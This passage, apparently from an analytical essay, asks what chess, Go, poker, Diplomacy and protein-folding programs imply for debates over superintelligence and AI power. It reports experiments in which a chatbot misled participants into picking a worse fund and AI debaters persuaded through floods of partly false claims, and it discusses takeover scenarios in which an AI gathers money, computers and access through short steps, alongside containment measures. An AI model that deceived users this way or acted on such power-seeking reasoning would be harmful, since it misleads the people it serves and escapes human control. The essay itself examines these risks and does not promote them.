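The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model. Telling participants that their bank had provided it and could profit from their choice made no detectable difference. Financial understanding did not protect people either. Among participants who had invested enough to make the fund with the lower management fee the better choice, 88 per cent chose correctly without advice, but only about 48 per cent did when the chatbot promoted the other fund.

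The AI clearly beat the ordinary people. Its lead over the professionals was not statistically significant. Only about 100 participants heard a professional promote the worse fund, so the true difference could be anywhere from 7 points in the professionals' favour to 14 in the AI's. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would tie with trained people.

The losses were also tiny. Under the experiment's payment formula, the worse fund cost a participant at most about 9 pence on average, and almost nothing if the amount invested was near the point where the two funds paid the same. And nobody knowingly acted against their own interest, because the adviser had misled them about which fund was better. Fraud often works this way, so the result is worrying, but it does not show that AI could persuade someone to knowingly make a sacrifice. Cicero, the Diplomacy program, was worse than people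 at changing the plans of other players, who were trying to win and knew that a program might betray them.

### Speed outside chess

The persuasion experiments count against the claim that speed rarely matters. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6).

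The likely reason is that a faster writer can fit in more facts, or what sound like facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports something similar about forecasting. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes speed and capacity as AI's main advantage. In half an hour a language model can do research that would take de Neufville a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. People often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and a machine can do the analysis. In the Brier example, this is how a forecaster gets from 0.21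 to 0.17.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they meant fast calculation and quick reactions, not the amount someone can read or write in a day. In that narrower sense, forecasting and persuasion do not contradict their claim. But machines have also overtaken people at work without time pressure. Biologists could spend months working out a protein's shape, and AlphaFold's advantage came from patterns it had learned, not from trying shapes faster.

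Protein structure also shows how hard it is to tell in advance which of Narayanan's limits applies. Much of the missing information was already in public databases, in a form that people could not use, although the problem had looked like a gap in knowledge that only experiments could fill.

### Proofs that mathematicians had not found

Mathematicians can take as long as they like over a proof. In 2024 AlphaProof and a geometry program fell just short of a gold medal in a contest for school students. By late 2026 AI had settled questions that had defeated professionals for decades:

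- Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude. It came as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.
- OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Many other results had relied on it, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation and says that a Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input.
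- OpenAI released a proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Andreas Maier's article on the result notes that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

People still contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's account, Alpöge guided the work until, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Not every famous problem is within reach, since P versus NP was still open in early December 2026.

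Speed surely helped the AI models, which can try many approaches and write out millions of lines of proof. But mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so slow calculation is a poor explanation for their failure to prove it. A mathematical statement also has no irreducible error, because chance plays no part in whether it is true. Narayanan and Kapoor made no prediction about proofs in their essay, but these results mean that their "relatively few" tasks with much room for improvement over human performance include proving theorems, one of the most demanding intellectual occupations.

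### Work that a computer can check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani make a different distinction, between verifiable tasks, where somebody can check whether an answer is right, and open-ended ones. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change.

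This distinction explains the programs' record better than their speed does. Developers could score every attempt that AlphaZero, AlphaProof and AlphaFold made in training and strengthen whatever worked.

A task can be hard to learn even when its answers can be checked. Every forecasting question eventually has an answer, but because of chance, a single answer is weak evidence of how good the forecast was. If it takes hundreds of questions to tell whether a forecast of 0.7 is better than one of 0.6, a system in training has the same difficulty. It also has to wait for events, or practise on old questions whose results it hasn't already seen.

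AI can also outperform people at tasks that have no right answer. No computer can certify that an argument about immigration policy is the best one, yet AI moved people's opinions further than champion debaters did. Researchers could measure the effect by asking people for their opinions before and after, and developers could train AI on the same measurement. So whether a task is like chess depends partly on whether anyone has found an easy way to score the work, and that can change. Mathematicians once had to check every proof by reading it, but computers can now do much of that checking using Lean.

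Some work is hard to score the way a chess game is scored. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a lawyer preparing a court filing, where there is no single correct answer and reasonable people disagree about strategy. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to test, but AI that did it well would change the profession much less. Researchers therefore know most about AI's performance on tasks that, like chess, have a clear score. They know much less about tasks like the filing, including whether a good lawyer is already close to the best that anyone could do.

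## Can sceptics and defenders both rely on these cases?

Sceptics about superintelligence point out that ordinary life continued after machines won at chess. Defenders of the *superintelligence view*, which holds that AI may surpass people at nearly everything and thereby gain decisive power, emphasise that the machines won at all. Both observations are true, but people conclude too much from them.

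### The two arguments

The sceptic argues:

1. Programs became better than the best people at chess, Go and poker, and can predict protein structures that no unaided person could.
2. None of these programs gained power over people, who stayed in charge and carried on playing and working.
3. Being better than people at a task is therefore compatible with normal life.
4. AI that is better than people at many more tasks will be compatible with normal life too.

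Stafford, who takes comfort from chess, stops short of this conclusion. He argues that what happens to jobs depends on collective choices, and he worries more about large companies choosing AI's values than about what AI might eventually be able to do.

The defender argues:

1. People said that machines could not do these tasks.
2. Machines did them.
3. Before long, the machines did as well without human help as with it.
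4. Machines will therefore do the other tasks that people now consider beyond them, and will outgrow human help there too.

The record of predictions is more mixed than the defender's opening premise implies. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1996 he predicted that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue 6–0, but Kasparov won only 4–2. Optimists also made mistakes. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped that ten people could make significant progress towards general AI in two months, as Narayanan and Kapoor recall in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

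### Programs with no means to act

The sceptic's conclusion that superhuman AI is safe does not follow if these programs gained no power only because they were narrow and had no way to act. AlphaZero, for example, could only output moves, so its record does not show that a superhuman system with more ways to act would be safe.

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman compare AlphaZero with a $10 calculator, which is better than anyone at arithmetic but doesn't worry people. They give three reasons why people find AlphaZero more worrying: it needs no human partner, its makers don't fully understand how it works, and it learned in training to accept short-term losses, such as a sacrificed queen, for a distant goal. These features did no harm in a program that only plays board games, but they could matter in a system with wider abilities and access to the world.

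The sceptic can reply that people chose to give these programs no access to anything else, and can make the same choice again. Chess engines play just as well without such access, but a general assistant becomes more useful with every account and tool its owner lets it use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to discourage people from handing over too much control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

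The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters, not the most careful, will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this happened mostly without their institutions' involvement. But a doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision, so the figure is evidence of how quickly professionals take advice from AI and doesn't measure how quickly they give up control.

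### Tasks with exact rules and scores

The defender's conclusion does not follow if machines succeeded because the tasks had exact rules and clear scores. Barak and Edelman explain why this would matter for training. Suppose a system earns a reward only at the end of a series of steps, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is

0.9^H

where H is the number of steps. That is 35 per cent for 10 steps but only 0.5 per cent for 50. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try something else, whereas a company can't replay last year.

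Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about self-driving cars. AlphaZero improved by repeatedly playing and learning from the results, and it surpassed people within hours. Developers of self-driving cars used much the same loop, but took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads hurt people. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, the obstacle is how much experience a machine needs, and there is no reason to think machines will always need more than people do. That may be true, but AlphaZero's success doesn't support it, since AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself.

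AlphaFold had no exact rules for how proteins fold, so exact rules can't fully explain these successes. But it had measured structures to learn from, and AI's recent mathematical proofs came in a field where a computer can check the answer. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports a test without such a check, in which AI agents tried to carry out open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. That supports the sceptic for now, but chess programs also lost to masters for decades before they won, and Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

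Defenders often complain that sceptics choose a harder test whenever a machine passes the old one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a remark attributed to the AI pioneer John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to climbing what looks like the summit and finding a higher peak behind it. For example, people thought chess required general intelligence until a program without any played it well. It was reasonable to look for a better test after that, but if sceptics name the new test only after each success, no result can prove them wrong.

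### Three claims in one word

Words like "superhuman" and "superintelligent" make it easy to confuse being better than people at one task, being better at every task and being more powerful. Defenders tend to infer power from superhuman skill at one task, without evidence for the steps between. Sceptics tend to observe that programs better at one task gained no power, and conclude that programs better at every task would gain none either.

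The confusion also appears in politics. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, describes a speech to the United Nations in which President Trump proposed calling advanced AI "super intelligence" and said that whoever wins it "wins". He treated having the best system as the same as winning power. Stafford's title, *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, can mislead in the opposite direction, because readers may judge a general system by what happened with chess engines.

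*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three predictions that usually appear together: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far better than people at virtually every cognitive task, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. A person could accept one of these predictions and doubt the next.

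In a comment on Anthropic's figures for how much of its work it delegates to AI, Narayanan identifies further gaps. He argues that a company can delegate a task without automating it, and that automating tasks need not automate the whole process or speed up progress, let alone start an intelligence explosion. His example is programming, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

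Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that "more intelligent" has a single meaning, since any overall score depends on how much weight each ability gets. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected in their 2025 essay that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. The AI Futures Project answered them with a mock-serious 2017 paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to prove that no machine could be larger than a person. "Larger" might mean taller, heavier or wider, but a jumbo jet is ahead of a person on every measure, so it is larger however they are weighted. AlphaZero is ahead of people on very few measures of intelligence, so whether it counts as more intelligent depends on the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument also counts against some sceptics, because a general system could be extremely capable and still make odd mistakes like KataGo's misjudged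 rings.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate should be about power instead of intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but new knowledge and tools have given them the power to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool.

Some sceptics describe the feared outcome as the end of a chain in which AI systems become more capable, their capability gives them power, and people lose control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but would keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They would do this with known engineering methods, such as giving a system only the access it needs, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Defenders of the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can keep power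 from a sufficiently capable system, so they concentrate on *alignment*, which means making the system's goals compatible with human interests.

The obvious reply is that intelligence produced the technology that made people powerful. Comparing ancient people with modern ones can't show that intelligence matters little, because their intelligence hardly differs. People are much more intelligent than chimpanzees, but they also have language and pass on far more of what they learn. Barak and Edelman think these advantages matter more than the gap in individual intelligence. In their example, Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more discoveries to build on, not because he was cleverer.

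That is a good reason to doubt that one brilliant machine would automatically be powerful. It is less reassuring about AI systems in general, which can absorb the same accumulated knowledge and have begun to add to it with mathematical proofs.

A system could also understand something without being able to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* expresses doubt that it would be so simple. It cites the book's own argument that AI models are too complex for people to design them to behave predictably, and living cells may be just as hard to design.

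AlphaFold is the only one of the five systems whose results matter much outside its own task, and people have to act on those results before they have any effect. It predicts a structure in minutes, but laboratories still have to check the prediction, and a drug based on it would need years of trials. A sceptic can fairly cite this as a great gain in capability that brought only a gradual gain in power. A defender can answer that AlphaFold couldn't plan an experiment or run a laboratory, and that a more general system might do both. Even with such a system, trials would take time, because patients wouldn't respond to a drug any faster.

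### Chess as a model of conflict

According to the publisher's description of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a superintelligence could crush humanity as easily as programs beat the best chess players. The comparison reflects Yudkowsky's frequent point that anyone can predict that a stronger chess program will win, even though nobody can predict exactly where it will move. Without needing to know any of Stockfish's moves, the blogger titotal estimates in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that his chance of beating it is one in 1.3 million.

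Yudkowsky also imagines sending the design of an air conditioner to the eleventh century. People could build it from the plans, but the cold air would still surprise them because they would not know the physical law that makes it work. Similarly, an AI might use methods that nobody today would recognise as a threat.

The chess analogy is a good answer to anyone who feels safe merely because nobody can describe how an AI would win. But a chess player can be sure of losing to a much stronger opponent because there is a long record of games played under fixed rules from equal positions. No such record exists for conflict between humanity and AI. The analogy therefore shows that people could be sure of losing without foreseeing how, but it doesn't establish that they should be. Even in chess, a weaker player with a large enough head start can beat a much stronger one.

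Barak and Edelman argue that the analogy also gets the opponents wrong. In a real conflict, people would use every tool they had, including AI, so the contest would be between an AI with its own long-term goals and people assisted by AI systems that carry out short, checkable tasks. They imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI.

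An AI adviser could justify a decision by its effect on something measurable, such as market share, but an AI chief executive might pursue a strategy that, like some queen sacrifices, makes sense only to someone who can follow an enormous tree of possible replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would gain much in business or politics. Weather forecasts become less accurate further into the future, until the most sophisticated model does no better than a simple average. If companies and countries are unpredictable in the same way, extra skill at long-term planning soon stops helping.

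Barak and Edelman also cite test scores from the Swedish army. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and future doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if analytical ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. This is weak evidence, because companies also choose leaders for charm, energy and connections, which lowers the average score even if more ability would always help. Differences among people are also a poor guide to a machine far outside the human range.

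A more serious problem is that an AI might gain power without long-term forecasts. Money, computers and access to other systems are useful in almost any future, so an AI could gather them through short steps with clear results. A commenter on the essay adds that Barak and Edelman have to argue that no plan would work, because an AI would need only one that did.

But such a plan would also have to survive other people's reactions to it. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, argues that AI developers usually treat the world as a fixed source of feedback, although releasing a system changes the world it has to work in. The rules of chess don't change when one side is winning too easily, but financial regulators introduced new curbs on trading after automated trading apparently contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010. Being able to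 change the rules gives people an advantage that a chess player lacks, provided they notice the danger in time.

### Is this the centaur argument again?

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. Critics recognise this as Kasparov's argument for "centaur" teams, in which a human plays with a chess program's help. That argument held up for about a decade, until the human partner had little left to add. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this happened in chess.

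Their claim may also be true by definition, since a person can always match an AI by copying it. It is informative only if the person adds something.

The best answer to the critics is that people can contribute without improving the part of the work that AI does. Coey (2026) suggests a simple model:

output = min(A, B)

Suppose a firm's output is the smaller of A, the work done on tasks that AI can perform, and B, the work done on *bottleneck tasks* that it can't. If A is 10 and B is 20, output is 10. If AI raises A to 1,000, output rises only to 20, and the firm can then grow only by increasing B. Chess has no equivalent of B, because choosing moves is the whole job. Coey's bottleneck tasks include working out what the market will reward, and Narayanan expects people to keep the work between tasks that is hardest to specify.

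Coey assumes that AI can't do the bottleneck tasks. The model shows why people remain valuable while that is true, but not how long it will stay true. If AI learns those tasks too, people will stop adding value, as happened in centaur chess.

Narayanan's separate reason for keeping people involved is that they need points at which they can check and redirect the work, which doesn't require them to be better at it than the AI. A chess engine's owner can play badly and still decide which tournaments it enters. But competition could put companies that use such checks at a disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that if a person had to approve every decision, either the person would approve them without real review or a less safe rival would win the business. They prefer lighter checks, such as audits and monitoring.

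Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, want developers to aim for AI that is good at doing research together with people. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, also ends with a vision of "co-superintelligence", but says his account of AI's effects holds only if there is no break with the past, such as one caused by AI that improves itself. Both proposals are goals to work towards and don't depend on chess centaurs having lasted, but the history of chess gives no reason to expect such partnerships to last without deliberate effort.

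### How far should each case change anyone's mind?

An outcome is evidence for one view over another only if it was more likely on that view. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the outcome on one view / its probability on the other)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose someone considers the two views equally likely, then sees an outcome that had a probability of 0.99 under the first view and 0.95 under the second. The ratio is 1.04, so their confidence in the first view rises from 50 per cent to 51 per cent. Five such independent outcomes would raise it only to 55 per cent, whereas a single outcome with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 would raise it from 50 per cent to 75 per cent.

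The sceptic's main observation, that the programs gained no power, has a likelihood ratio very close to 1. Someone who fears superintelligence would have been just as sure as anyone else that a chess program would not take over a government. The successes themselves have to be judged case by case:

- **Chess:** Deep Blue's win hardly separates the views. Narayanan and Kapoor count chess among the few tasks where human slowness is a severe handicap, and defenders expect machines to win at everything eventually.
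- **Go:** AlphaGo Zero's rapid rise without human games was somewhat more likely if accumulated human knowledge is a weak barrier to AI, so it favours the defenders slightly. The exact rules of Go keep the effect small.
- **Poker:** The programs showed that a machine can win without reading faces or studying its opponents' habits. That was a surprise about poker, but it was about equally likely on either view of AI's future.
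- **Diplomacy:** Cicero's success in negotiating with people was a little more likely if social skills are within AI's reach. Its weakness at persuasion fits the sceptics' expectations, but its design explains that weakness well enough that defenders need not be surprised.
- **Protein folding:** AlphaFold gives the defenders their best evidence that machines can far outdo people's efforts outside games. The slow progress from structures to medicines fits the normal-technology view, but it was also likely on the superintelligence view, because AlphaFold can't run a clinical trial.

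These judgements are generous to both sides, because both developed their arguments after seeing many of the results. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in 2025, when all five systems already existed. Anyone who knows an outcome can adjust their view until that outcome looks likely. The cases also overlap. DeepMind built AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold, so counting each as separate evidence exaggerates their combined weight.

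### Which cases get cited

Both sides also choose examples that suit their case. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses AlphaZero's chess to argue that superintelligence would not be omnipotent, since AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries and experts can follow most of its moves. A commenter replies that the machine's advantage grows as games offer more room for strategy, from none in noughts and crosses to more in chess and more again in Go, so someone who looked only at noughts and crosses would conclude that superintelligence is useless.

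Famous cases are mostly successes. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a less famous failure, a tool for detecting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection). It seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One sign it had learned to use was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

A made-up example shows how much selection matters. Suppose developers try to build superhuman programs for 50 tasks. On one view each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, and on the other only 20 per cent. If somebody picks five of the tasks at random and finds that all five attempts succeeded, the likelihood ratio is

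(0.5 / 0.2)^5 ≈ 98

which is very strong evidence for the more optimistic view. But if somebody searches all 50 for five successes to write about, the search is almost certain to succeed on the first view and has a 98 per cent chance on the second. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.02, although the reader hears the same five stories. Chess, Go, poker, Diplomacy and protein folding are much closer to the second kind of sample.

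The AI Futures Project raises this problem about one of its own comparisons. It likens the dismissal of speculative AI risks to the dismissal of Covid-19 in early 2020, then asks whether it is unfair to choose that example over false alarms such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. It thinks the choice is fair because it asks only that people weigh uncertain risks with the best methods they have. That is sensible advice, but it is not an estimate of how often such warnings prove right.

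Choosing the tests before anyone knows the results avoids the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor did this with their predictions about forecasting and persuasion. A clear result on either would be better evidence than another success chosen afterwards.
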